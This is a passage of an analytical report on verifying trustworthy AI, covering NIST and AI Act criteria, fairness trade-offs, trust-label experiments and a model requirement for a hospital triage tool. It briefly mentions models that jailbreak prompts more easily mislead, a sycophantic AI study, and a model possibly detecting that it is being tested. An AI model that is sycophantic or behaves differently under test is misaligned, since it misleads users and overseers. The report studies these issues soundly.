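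The Ombudsman's inquiry began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, which argued that a few large companies dominate the standards work. The group had asked for the committee experts' affiliations, and the Commission answered that it held no documents showing them. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the inquiry on 25 November without finding maladministration. Two days later, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the Ombudsman announced that it had asked the Commission to be more open. Laux and colleagues object that developers decide which risks are acceptable. Moving that decision to a committee answers their objection only if the committee is not made up mostly of developers, which outsiders cannot easily check.

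### The weakest characteristic or the average

Even with a good measure for every characteristic, an assessor still needs a rule for combining them. NIST describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". It also says that creating trustworthy AI requires balancing the characteristics according to the context of use. These are different rules, as two imaginary triage tools scored on NIST's seven characteristics show.

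| | Uneven tool | Even tool |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Six of 0.9, one of 0.4 | Seven of 0.7 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Product | 0.21 | 0.08 |

The uneven tool scores higher on the average, but the even tool scores higher on the minimum. Unequal weights can reverse the result for the average only if the weak characteristic gets more than 40% of the total weight. Multiplying the scores would be the right rule if each score were the independent probability that the tool is good enough in that respect. The product is stricter than the average but also favours the uneven tool.

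The choice of rule also affects which changes count as improvements. NIST mentions that privacy-protecting techniques can reduce accuracy when data are scarce. Suppose such a technique raises a tool's privacy score from 0.75 to 0.95 and lowers its accuracy from 0.70 to 0.65. The average of the two rises from 0.725 to 0.80, but the minimum falls from 0.70 to 0.65. A supplier who judges the tool by its average score would adopt the technique, but one who judges it by its lowest score would not.

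One way to reconcile the two statements is to set a minimum score for each characteristic and allow trade-offs above it. The uneven tool fails if the minimum is 0.5, but if the minimum is 0.3, it passes and has a higher average than the even tool. NIST's text permits this reading but sets no minimums and leaves threshold values to human judgement. Article 9 of the AI Act is similar. It requires the remaining risk to be acceptable both for each hazard and overall, while the provider aims for "an appropriate balance" among its measures. The overall condition matters because many small risks that are acceptable individually can add up to an unacceptable total.

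Taking the minimum or the average only makes sense if the scores are comparable, and they usually aren't. A security score of 0.9 might mean that a tool resisted 90% of attempted attacks, while an accuracy score of 0.9 might mean that it classified 90% of patients correctly. The matching scores don't make these results equally good. If each characteristic has its own pass mark, nobody has to compare security with accuracy.

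Some characteristics may have no score. NIST's *Measure*, a guide to applying its framework, suggests that organisations define acceptable limits for performance and record which characteristics they will not measure, and why. A hospital should ask its supplier for that record, because a supplier who measures only five of the seven characteristics may have skipped the ones on which its system performs worst.

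### NIST's formula for user trust

NIST once published an explicit formula for combining characteristics. In a March 2021 draft, NISTIR 8332, Stanton and Jensen (2021), in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, modelled how much a user *u* trusts a system *s* in a context *a*. Put together, their equations give

*T*(*u*, *s*, *a*) = *U* × *X* × (Σ *p* × *m*) / *r*

*U* is the user's general readiness to trust AI, which depends on things like personality and experience. *X* is the quality of the user experience. For each of nine characteristics, *m* is the system's measured score and *p* is the weight the user gives that characteristic. The weights add up to 1. The risk of the context, *r*, runs from 1 to 10.

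Stanton and Jensen work through the cases of a doctor using a diagnostic system in critical care (*r* = 10) and a student using a music recommender (*r* = 2). For each characteristic, the table shows how important each user considers it, out of 10, and the system's score.

| Characteristic | Doctor's rating | Diagnostic system | Student's rating | Music system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9 | 90% | 9 | 90% |
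| Reliability | 9 | 95% | 9 | 95% |
| Resiliency | 9 | 85% | 9 | 85% |
| Objectivity | 3 | 100% | 3 | 0% |
| Security | 3 | 99% | 3 | 30% |
| Explainability | 10 | 75% | 2 | 2% |
| Safety | 10 | 85% | 2 | 5% |
| Accountability | 10 | 0% | 2 | 0% |
| Privacy | 2 | 80% | 5 | 0% |

Stanton and Jensen complete the calculation only for accuracy, and some of the weights they print for the doctor are wrong. For example, they give 9/65 as about 0.124, but it is 0.138. The original ratings give the diagnostic system a weighted average of 0.74, even though it scores zero for accountability, which the doctor rates as highly as any other characteristic. A perfect accountability score would raise the average only to 0.89. If the system were scored by its weakest characteristic instead, it would get zero.

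Dividing by risk causes a bigger problem. It reduces the diagnostic system's score to 0.07, while the music system gets 0.29 despite doing no better on any characteristic and worse on five. At the highest level of risk, even a flawless diagnostic system could not score above 0.1. In Coleman's rule, higher stakes raise the probability that a trustor requires, which makes more sense than lowering her estimate of the system. However, Stanton and Jensen present their equations as illustrations and list how to rate risk as an open question.

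Unlike most policy texts, the draft has a variable for the trustor. But it models how much a user will trust a system, not how much she should. The quantities depend on the user's perceptions. A better interface raises *T* through *X* even if the predictions stay the same, which is how unwarranted trust arises in Jacovi and colleagues' example.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, asked NIST to add "loyalty" to the nine characteristics. Its comment on the draft, *NIST FLI Response to Trust and AI* (2022), uses the medical case as an example and suggests that loyalty could come in degrees, since a system might serve several parties. Loyalty would have been the closest item on any of the policy lists to benevolence in the 1995 model of ability, benevolence and integrity.

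NIST withdrew the draft on 4 January 2023 without giving a reason or naming a replacement. Later that month it published its Risk Management Framework, which lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI but gives no formula. NIST now keeps the project's page, *AI User Trust*, for historical purposes and describes the work as a foundation for its later research on measuring trust.

That research, which NIST summarises in *Human-Centered SI*, uses questionnaires. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order substituted for "AI". Researchers asked federal employees and members of the public to imagine using AI systems in various contexts, and measured their trust with existing scales for trust in automation. Scores on the scales were related to predictors and outcomes of trust mostly as theory predicts. NIST then used the findings to write questions for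 field tests in ARIA, a programme that also tested what AI applications could do and tried to make them misbehave.

The same page describes the TEVV-Athlon, a 2026 draft method for organisations that want to assemble tests of AI systems around their own objectives. Two hospitals with different objectives could therefore design different tests for the same triage tool.

### Benchmarks that score the characteristics

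Researchers have also built benchmark suites, or collections of standard tests, to score language models on lists like these. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann and colleagues, October 2024) interprets the AI Act's principles as technical requirements and matches these with existing tests, which give scores from 0 to 1.

Reuters reported the first results, in which models from Alibaba, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral all averaged at least 0.75. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored highest, at 0.89. On discriminatory output, however, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.46 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5 72B Chat 0.37. These models are far behind today's, so the scores don't show how current systems perform, but they do show that a model can average well and still do poorly on one requirement. The Act sets no minimum score, so 0.75 does not mean that a model is three quarters of the way to compliance.

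An earlier suite, *DecodingTrust* (Wang et al., 2023), covers eight areas, including toxicity, stereotypes, privacy and fairness. GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5 on standard tests but was easier to mislead with prompts designed to make it misbehave, possibly because it followed instructions more closely. A hospital whose staff type ordinary notes could therefore reasonably choose GPT-4, while a public website whose users might try such prompts could choose GPT-3.5.

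### Fairness measures that conflict

For fairness, the difficulty starts before anyone combines characteristics, because common measures of fairness conflict with one another. Suppose a hospital wants its triage tool to treat two groups of patients alike in the following ways:

- The tool catches the same share *t* of urgent patients in each group.
- When it flags a patient as urgent, it is right equally often, with probability *v*.
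- It wrongly flags the same share *f* of non-urgent patients.

Let *p* be the share of patients in a group who are urgent. Out of *N* patients, the tool correctly flags *pNt*. Since these are a share *v* of all its flags, it raises *pNt*(1 − *v*)/*v* false alarms. Dividing by the number of non-urgent patients, (1 − *p*)*N*, gives

*f* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *t* × (1 − *v*)/*v*

If *t* and *v* are the same for both groups but *p* is not, *f* must differ, unless the tool never raises a false alarm or catches nobody. Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017 in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan had proved a similar result for risk scores in 2016 in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*.

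For example, suppose there are 1,000 older and 1,000 younger patients, and 20% of the older and 10% of the younger are urgent. The tool catches 90% of the urgent patients in each group, and 60% of its flags in each group are correct. Among older patients, it makes 180 correct flags and 120 false alarms, so it wrongly flags 15% of the 800 who are not urgent. Among younger patients, it makes 90 correct flags and 60 false alarms, so it wrongly flags 6.7% of the 900 who are not urgent.

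The hospital could equalise the false-alarm rate instead. If the tool still catches 90% of urgent patients in both groups but wrongly flags 10% of non-urgent patients in each, its flags are right 69% of the time for older patients and 50% of the time for younger ones. Nurses might then learn to take warnings about younger patients less seriously.

The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had labelled Black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. The program's maker replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups. Both findings could be true because the two groups had different recorded rates of reoffending.

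More data or a better model can reduce the errors, but as long as the tool makes some false alarms and the groups differ in how many patients are urgent, somebody has to choose which measure to equalise. For triage, catching the same share of urgent patients in each group seems most important, because a missed patient can die, while a false alarm mostly wastes time. None of the four policy lists specifies which measure to equalise. The European committee is drafting a standard on measuring and managing bias, which could specify one for some uses. Without a specified measure, two suppliers can equalise different measures and both advertise their triage tools as fair.

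## Whether meeting the policy requirements leads people to trust AI appropriately

A certificate can change public trust only if people hear about it and think differently of the system as a result. European policy assumes both will happen. Bareis (2024), in *The trustification of AI*, quotes a 2020 White Paper in which the European Commission called trustworthiness "a prerequisite" for people to take up digital technology. *Beyond digital pessimism*, from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, traces the same reasoning from the EU's 2016 data protection law to the AI Act. On this reasoning, if laws prevent harm, people will be more willing to use digital services, and the market will grow.

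This causal claim has three steps: rules make AI systems more trustworthy, people therefore trust them more, and people who trust them use them more. Nobody can measure how much the AI Act improves triage tools until its requirements for these tools take effect. The game models suggest that penalties could make developers more careful if someone enforces them.

Another study found a correlation between trust and use. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine investing up to €100,000 of inherited money through an adviser, which for most of them was an AI system. Trust in the AI adviser accounted for 24% of the variation in how much people invested. But participants chose the sum before answering the questions about trust, so some may have fitted their answers to their choice.

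Regulation can also discourage use. *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey experiment with more than a thousand American managers. Reading about proposed AI regulations made them take safety, privacy, bias and transparency more seriously but reduced their intention to adopt AI. Consumers may respond differently because they don't have to pay for compliance, but it is managers who decide whether a hospital buys a triage tool, not patients.

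### Trust that matches the system

More trust is an improvement only where people trusted too little before. In the standard account, a 2004 paper on trust in automation, John Lee and Katrina See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the system is. Too much trust leads to misuse, in which people rely on a system for things it does badly, and too little leads to disuse, in which they turn down help that would have benefited them.

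Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, give an example of fatal misuse. In the 2003 Iraq war, the American Patriot missile-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft it had mistaken for missiles, killing three people. The operators had time to examine the tracks and stop the interceptors, but their training had taught them to trust the system rather than question unusual reports. Earlier successes against real missiles had added to their confidence.

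A group's average trust can be right even when everyone in it is miscalibrated. Suppose one triage tool catches 95% of urgent patients and another catches 75%, and nurses believe that each catches 85%. Their average estimate is correct, but they underrate the better tool by 10 points and overrate the worse one by 10. If both tools then receive a "trustworthy AI" label and the nurses raise both estimates to 90%, their error falls to 5 points for the better tool but rises to 15 for the worse one. A label helps nurses tell the tools apart only if it raises trust in the better tool more than in the worse one. An experiment showing that people trust labelled systems more therefore does not establish that labels improve calibration.

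### Asking people and watching them

Researchers measure trust either by asking people about it or by observing their behavior. Razin and Alexander count more than 60 proposed measures of trust in AI and autonomous systems. Tausch and colleagues asked participants to rate statements about the adviser, such as "I can depend on" it, from 1 to 5, and also measured behavior by the sum participants invested.

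The results can disagree because behaviour also depends on factors other than trust, such as a hospital's protocol or how busy a nurse is. Advice can also sway people who say they distrust its source.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a mismatch between questionnaire answers and behaviour among 2,610 participants. They used a sycophantic AI system, one that tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. A plain notice that the system was an AI made no detectable difference. Warnings about its sycophancy lowered people's reported trust in its morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and in its performance by 0.11. Both effects are small, and the second is below the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The warnings did even less to reduce the influence of the system's advice on people's behaviour,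 which suggests that they gave users hardly any protection.

### Experiments with certificates and labels

Tausch and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four advisers. One AI adviser came with no information about its quality. A second AI adviser had a certificate from TÜV, a German inspection body, and a third had a mathematical proof that it took clients' preferences into account. The fourth was a certified human.

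| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Mean investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no information | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI with certificate | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI with proof | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Certified human | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof significantly changed people's trust or the amount they invested. Tausch and colleagues see the higher median investment with the proof as a hint that it affected behaviour without affecting reported trust. This is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce differences in investment at least this large more than 40% of the time.

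Ignoring the proof may have been reasonable, because it did not promise good returns, the materials barely explained formal verification, and the money was imaginary. But participants responded strongly to the investment's outcome. Half learned that the adviser had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher among those who learned of a gain, even though the text also named the market as a cause. Tausch and colleagues consider this a problem, because an investment's result depends on much besides the adviser's quality.

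Other researchers found that a simple certification label for trustworthy AI did increase both trust and the intention to use a system, in three experiments reported in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026). A label that also displayed the principles of trustworthy AI worked better. The first experiment had only 128 participants, recruited through social media and direct messages.

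*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) tested the label closest to European policy, a traffic-light scale based on the expert group's seven requirements. A hundred people judged fictional smart fridges and voice assistants. Higher grades increased their trust, their intention to use the products and the price they thought fair. They rated products without a label about the same as products with a middle grade. *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025) reports the same pattern for labels about data security and privacy, from a similar experiment with 102 people.

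Differences in experimental design may explain part of the disagreement. In Pfeuffer's 2025 experiment, every participant saw low, middle and high grades, which made the differences easy to notice. Tausch's participants each saw only one adviser, with no other to compare it to. A hospital comparing several triage tools is more like Pfeuffer's participants, while a patient who encounters one tool is more like Tausch's.

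Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally did not affect trust, but that people trusted the AI system more if they trusted the institution behind the seal. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes another explanation for the mixed results, a "tipping point" theory in which labels affect trust most for moderately trustworthy systems and little for very bad systems or very good ones, such as the best triage tool on the market.

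Labels also affect how much people trust unlabelled products. In the experiments by de Almeida and colleagues, people who had seen a labelled system trusted unlabelled systems less. CISPA, a German research centre for information security, reports that labels identifying AI-generated images had the opposite effect, making people more likely to believe unlabelled content, even when it was false. People draw conclusions from a missing label, which makes sense only if everything that qualifies for a label has one. A small supplier that couldn't afford certification would lose trust that its excellent triage tool deserved.

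### Whether trust follows quality

The advisers, fridges and voice assistants in these experiments did not exist, so people's trust could depend on the labels but not on the quality of the products. Pfeuffer used invented products in order to study perception separately from actual trustworthiness.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, varied an actual feature of AI answers, the validity of their references. A representative sample of 4,927 American adults saw answers that Google's AI had written to nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines. Some answers came with references, which were valid for some participants and broken, invalid or made up for others. References increased trust equally whether or not they were valid.

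Two other features affected trust in ways that had little to do with quality. Using coloured highlighting to show the AI's confidence lowered trust, whether that confidence was high or low. Trust also rose or fell with the percentage of earlier users said to have found the answer helpful, a figure that Li and Aral had drawn at random. People who trusted the AI's answers more spent less time evaluating them, so they were probably less likely to notice a bad reference. The experiment varied the references but not the accuracy of the answers, so it does not show whether people can tell a good answer from a bad one.

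Explanations can also lead users to rely too much on a system, according to research cited by Razin and Alexander. They argue that signs of transparency can reassure people even when the transparency isn't real, and that transparency about a bad system ought to lower trust. A transparency rule that worked would therefore raise trust in some triage tools and lower it in others, and its effect on average trust could be zero.

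None of these experiments shows that people trust AI systems more when the systems work better. An experiment could test this by giving accurate labels to good and bad systems and checking whether the labels widened the gap between people's trust in the good ones and their trust in the bad ones. This would come close to testing for warranted trust, which changes when the system's trustworthiness does.

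### What people say about regulation

Surveys find strong support for regulation. In a national British survey, 7 in 10 people said they would feel more comfortable with AI if there were laws about it (Ada Lovelace Institute, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*). The Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* reports that 89% of the British public consider independent regulation of AI important, and that 51% do not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest. In *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (2023), respondents ranked national laws among the most important ways to increase trust, although they rated their own knowledge of AI as low.

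In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, people tended to trust their own country most to regulate AI, and more of them trusted the EU than the United States or China (Combs, 2025, *AI anxiety*). If the effect of a seal depends on its issuer, as Wischnewski and colleagues found, a European certificate could raise trust in the same AI system more in one country than in another.

The British respondents were predicting their own reactions, and such predictions can be wrong. Tausch and colleagues cite surveys in which about 71% of investors who had used automated advisers called certification very important in choosing one. In their own experiment, a certificate made no significant difference.

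Questions about trust in "AI" also have no right answer that a regulator could compare with the public's answers, because the term covers both good and bad tools. A well-informed person would trust a good triage tool but not a bad one.

### Trust in institutions and trust between people

In *Beyond trustworthy AI*, Mehmet Unver argues that the AI Act turns trust into an outcome that experts certify, displacing the trust people have in one another and in institutions. He calls the result a "trust gap" between systems that comply with the rules and systems that people trust. He would narrow it by involving the public in governing AI, for example through citizens' panels and a role for civil society in writing standards. Bareis adds that EU documents present the whole conformity system as trustworthy, which means users have to trust providers and assessors.

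Amugongo and colleagues draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships, and treat trust as a moral relationship that requires honesty, commitment and respect. They argue that developers build this relationship by working with communities over a long period, and that no audit can replace that work. They also argue that people who have experienced surveillance or discrimination may have good reason to distrust an AI system that meets every standard.

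It can be hard to judge whether trust in an AI system is well calibrated, because people may be responding to the institution that uses it. Suppose a triage tool catches 97% of urgent patients, and a patient distrusts it because the hospital has ignored her pain before. She trusts the tool too little given its accuracy, but her distrust may be well calibrated to the hospital, which decides what happens after the tool has classified her. Researchers should establish whom or what people distrust before reporting that they trust an AI system too little.

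Even if trust is moral, however, a good relationship with a supplier isn't a reliable guide to the quality of its tools. A supplier could spend years working respectfully with a community and still sell it a tool that misses torn aortas. The community would have good reason to trust the supplier's intentions, but it would need tests to know whether to trust the tool.

### The comparison with medicines and aircraft

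A defender of certification can reply that modern societies deal with most dangerous technology by trusting institutions. Few passengers can judge an aircraft's design and few patients can read a clinical trial, so they rely on regulators, usually with good results. In *Technology and (Dis)Trust* (Bogucki, Fedorczyk and colleagues, 2025), Chiara Toscano gives this reply a theoretical basis. She argues that the law should institutionalise distrust of those who provide and use AI, because people can trust a technology when someone else has the job of being suspicious of it.

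The reply succeeds against the claim that institutional trust is not real trust. But it supports AI certificates only as far as the institutions behind them resemble those for medicines and aircraft, and at present there are several differences:

- **Evidence before sale.** A new medicine normally has to show benefit in clinical trials, and a regulator reviews the results. The AI Act sets no minimum accuracy and lets many providers assess their own systems.
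- **Stability.** Each batch of a medicine has to match the approved product. A triage model can change overnight, and someone has to recognise the change as substantial before the Act requires a new assessment.
- **Visible failure.** Everyone notices when an airliner crashes, and investigators look for the cause. When a triage tool misses a torn aorta, the death may look like bad luck or an ordinary delay.
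- **Track record.** Passengers can rely on decades of safe flights. The AI Act's high-risk rules have no record yet.

Medicines resemble AI more than aircraft do in that a rare side effect, like a fault in an AI system, can go unnoticed for years. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports after approving a medicine, and the AI Act likewise requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. Patients also rely on more than the regulator. *The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act and trust* describes trust in healthcare as a network of patients, healthcare providers and regulators that depends partly on personal contact. A doctor who prescribes a medicine can explain the choice and change it. A nurse using a triage tool can explain and change its recommendation only if the hospital gives her the time and authority to overrule it.

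Aviation also shows that people can misplace their trust when the institution certifying a product is weak. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The American regulator had certified the aircraft but delegated much of the work to Boeing. Passengers who trusted the certificate had no way to tell that the checking behind it was inadequate.

### Public trust as a measure of trustworthiness

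The evidence does not support treating public trust as a measure of how trustworthy AI is. Invented references raised trust as much as valid ones, and a mathematical proof did not detectably raise it. If a regulator made public trust a target, suppliers would also have a reason to raise it in the easiest way, and adding references to a system's answers is easier than correcting the answers. Razin and Alexander note that vendors already have an interest in maximising trust, whether or not their systems deserve it.

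Surveys of trust are still useful for finding problems that tests have missed. If patients in one district distrust a triage tool that performs well in trials, the hospital should find out whether the trials included people like them and how its staff have treated them.

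## What a verifiable trust requirement would have to specify

Public trust is a poor guide to whether a triage tool deserves trust, so somebody has to check the tool against a requirement precise enough that the tool could fail it. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, wanted AI developers to move from ethical principles to "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that people can support or undermine with evidence. To make such a claim, a developer would have to replace the vague "Our triage tool is safe" with something like "It misses fewer than 1 in 20 urgent patients at this hospital."

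The 2020 report listed ways to make such claims easier to check, including outside audits, rewards for people who find flaws, audit trails, and precise measurement of the computing power a project uses. It also recommended a task force on how to run and fund outside audits. Progress since then has been slow. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products. It proposes four levels of assurance and places the best current practice at the lowest. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels.

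The models of trust supply a complete list of what a claim has to contain, because a requirement can state or omit each of their variables. Neither report gives such a list.

### Where the fields come from

The requirement's first four fields come from the relation "A trusts B to do X in context C": who relies on the system, what they are trusting, the behaviour promised and the conditions of use. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's model, people can also depend on a system to different degrees. Patients cannot opt out, so the requirement should name them as well as the nurses. It should also name both the tool and its supplier, because the tool has the competence but only the supplier can be willing to maintain it.

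Under the contract model, the promise has to be one that the tool could fail to meet. It must limit false alarms as well as missed patients, because a tool that classes everybody as urgent never misses anyone. Someone also has to monitor whether the conditions of use are met. If the supplier promises that the tool will catch 95% of urgent patients whose records are complete, but staff complete the records of only 80% of urgent patients, the promise guarantees that the tool will catch only 76% of all urgent patients. The supplier has still kept the promise.

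Probabilistic models supply the definition of failure, the tolerated failure rate, the evidence and the confidence level. The tolerated rate depends on the stakes. By Coleman's rule, a tool that succeeds 95% of the time is worth relying on only if a miss is less than 19 times as bad as a correct warning is good. A hospital that thinks a miss is worse than that needs a tool with a higher success rate.

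Game-theoretic models also include what the supplier and the verifier stand to lose. Given the chance of being caught, the penalty for skipping maintenance has to outweigh what the supplier saves. For auditors, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before anyone moves between an AI company and its auditor.

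Bashir and colleagues define trust as reduced monitoring, which suggests that a requirement should specify which checks the user may drop after the tool is approved. Without this, the document sets a quality standard for the tool and doesn't specify what nurses can do differently. But if nurses stop re-examining patients the tool classes as not urgent, they will stop discovering the urgent cases it misses, so they should keep re-examining a random sample.

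The approval's expiry date comes from two models. In Jacovi and colleagues' account, trust in a tool is warranted only if it would change when the tool's ability changed, so an approval that stays in force after a serious decline in ability produces unwarranted trust. In Jøsang and Ismail's account, outcomes count for less as evidence as they age.

### A requirement for the triage tool

The numbers below are illustrative.

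1. **Who relies and who is affected.** Nurses in the hospital's emergency department rely on the tool to decide whom a doctor sees first. Adults who arrive there are affected.
2. **Who and what they trust.** They trust version 4.2 of the tool, with its threshold for urgency set at 0.30, and the company that supplies and maintains it.
3. **Promise.** The tool classes adults with a time-critical condition, such as a torn aorta, as urgent, and other adults as not urgent.
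4. **Conditions.** Staff enter the patient's age, symptoms, pulse and blood pressure within ten minutes of arrival. The hospital reports every month how often they manage this.
5. **Failure.** The tool may miss fewer than 5% of urgent adults, and fewer than 5% of those with a torn aorta. It may wrongly flag fewer than 20% of other adults. Two doctors who have not seen its output decide from the records, 30 days later, who was urgent.
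6. **Evidence.** In a silent trial in this department, the tool misses at most 38 of 1,000 urgent adults and wrongly flags at most 370 of 2,000 others. In records pooled from other hospitals, it misses at most 2 of 124 torn aortas. Each result supports its limit with 95% confidence.
7. **Verifier.** The hospital chooses a testing laboratory and pays it the same fee whatever the result. The laboratory compensates patients if it issues a wrong certificate after departing from the test procedure.
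8. **Checking.** Nurses may stop repeating the assessment of patients whom the tool classes as not urgent, except for one in ten chosen at random and everyone with sudden, tearing chest pain. They may always overrule the tool.
9. **Expiry.** Approval ends after twelve months. It ends sooner if the supplier changes the tool outside an agreed plan, the hospital changes the threshold, or monitoring shows that the tool no longer keeps a limit.
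10. **Penalty and remedy.** The supplier pays €2 million if it hides a fault or skips agreed maintenance. Patients and families who complain get a written answer within 30 days. While approval is suspended, nurses sort patients themselves.

In a silent trial, the tool classifies real patients but nobody sees its output, and nurses sort the patients as before. The hospital learns how the tool performs on its own patients without exposing them to its mistakes. A tool built on a language model would also be less likely to detect that it is being tested, since it receives the same notes as in ordinary use.

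The test on torn aortas is small, which mostly hurts good suppliers. A tool that really misses 3% of torn aortas meets the promised standard but has only a 28% chance of passing. One that misses 1% passes about 87% of the time. A supplier can improve its chances by paying for a larger test, in which luck matters less.

The table compares this requirement with the AI Act, NIST's voluntary framework and ISO/IEC's 2022 definition of trustworthiness.

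| Field | AI Act | NIST | ISO/IEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who relies and who is affected | Partly, through the intended purpose | Suggests identifying them | "Stakeholders", unnamed |
| Who and what they trust | Provider and version | Partly | A product, service or organisation; no version |
| Promise | Provider writes the intended purpose | Specific intended use | "Expectations", unstated |
| Conditions | Provider writes them | Context of use | Mentioned in a note |
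| Failure and tolerated rate | Provider chooses | Suggests limits but sets none | None |
| Evidence and confidence | Tests, but no confidence level | Objective evidence, but no confidence level | Objective evidence, but no confidence level |
| Verifier | Provider or outside assessor | Suggests independent assessors | None |
| Checking the user may drop | None | None | None |
| Expiry | After a substantial modification | Suggests monitoring, but no expiry | None |
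| Penalty and remedy | Fines, complaints and explanations | Suggests ways to appeal | None |

The AI Act has an entry in nearly every row, but often the entry is only a requirement that the provider fill in the field. The row on checking is empty for all three. The Act requires human oversight, but a hospital could comply and still not know whether its nurses should re-examine every patient or one in ten.

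### Whether an updated tool is the same trustee

Suppose the supplier replaces version 4.2 with version 4.3 overnight. Under the AI Act, the tool becomes a new system and needs a new conformity assessment if the change is a "substantial modification", meaning one that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that alters the intended purpose or affects compliance with the Act's requirements. A fall in the catch rate from 96% to 93% would clearly break the promise in the requirement above, but it is hard to say whether it would affect compliance with the Act, which sets no minimum catch rate.

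*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* describes a harder case, also in emergency triage. A respiratory disease sends many more older patients than usual to a hospital. For about a month the supplier retrains the tool overnight, and it adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. The hospital's own engineers also make changes, which the supplier does not oversee. Accuracy stays stable, and the supplier insists that the tool is the same. Many clinicians disagree, partly because the explanations have become useless for talking to patients' families.

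According to the paper, an AI system remains the same system over time if it keeps its function, its trustworthiness profile (the list of requirements it has to meet) and its trustworthiness level (an overall grade for how well it meets them). The new constraints and explanations change the profile, so the tool is no longer the same system unless the supplier had planned for them.

This is a strange account of when a tool remains the same tool. It implies that a tool becomes a different one if it improves, or if an epidemic lowers its grade without anyone touching it. We don't call a car a different car when its brakes wear out. The account makes more sense as a rule about evidence, because a driver learns little from a certificate for good brakes once the brakes have worn out.

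The paper suggests combining qualities such as accuracy, safety and explainability into a few broad grades, so that a small dip in one of them does not trigger a new assessment. But a tool that misses torn aortas could then still earn a good grade if it explained its results well. It would be safer to have only two grades, one for tools that meet every limit and one for the rest.

After an update, a hospital can ask which evidence is now out of date, since some of it may still hold. It can then mostly avoid deciding yes or no whether the tool is still the same tool. If the supplier redesigns only the screen, the silent trial still shows how many urgent patients the tool catches, though nurses may respond differently to its warnings. If the supplier retrains the model, the hospital needs a new trial, but the supplier is still subject to the same penalties.

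An update can also change which organisation the nurses are trusting. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that an organisation takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a system it has bought. If the hospital's engineers have changed the model, the second field should name the hospital too, and the supplier should not pay for faults the engineers introduced.

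### Copies in other hospitals

In the same example, the supplier has sold the tool to twelve institutions, so a regulator who finds a fault at one has to decide whether the tools at the other eleven have it too. The AI Act has no test for whether two stand-alone high-risk systems count as the same. Under the paper's approach, the regulator would compare their function, profile and level at the same moment.

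In *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems*, Ceragioli and Primiero (2025) define grades of sameness between a system and a copy that shares its learning algorithm or its training data, but not both. In the strictest grade, the copy gives every possible answer the same probability as the original. The next grade requires this only for the answers that matter. For example, if a program rates hepatitis from absent to extreme and a hospital cares only about ratings of moderate or worse, the copy may give the milder ratings different probabilities. Two weaker grades allow further differences.

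These grades measure agreement with the original, so a copy that repeats all the original's mistakes can get a perfect grade, and correcting them would lower it. The hospital therefore needs separate evidence that the original works well for patients like its own.

Earlier research that Ceragioli and Primiero cite found that an inexact copy inherits the original's violations of safety properties, but not necessarily its successes. The result is about formal models of programs, but it suggests that a serious fault at one of the twelve institutions should prompt a check at all of them, while a successful trial at one should not be enough to approve the tool at the others.

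### Updates that users cannot see

An update can meet every commitment made about a tool and still mislead its users. *Update Opacity* describes cases where users cannot tell why a new version gives a different answer from the old one for the same patient. In its main example, a hospital upgrades its brain scanners and the supplier retrains a stroke triage tool on the new images. Overall accuracy improves slightly, but the tool now recommends transferring some older patients more often. Doctors who have spent eight months learning when to rely on the tool don't know that what they learned is out of date.

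Notifying users of every update would make the important ones easy to miss, so the paper proposes a threshold. The supplier records the tool's measured qualities when the hospital starts using it, then adds up how much each has changed since. If the total exceeds a limit ε, the supplier must tell users.

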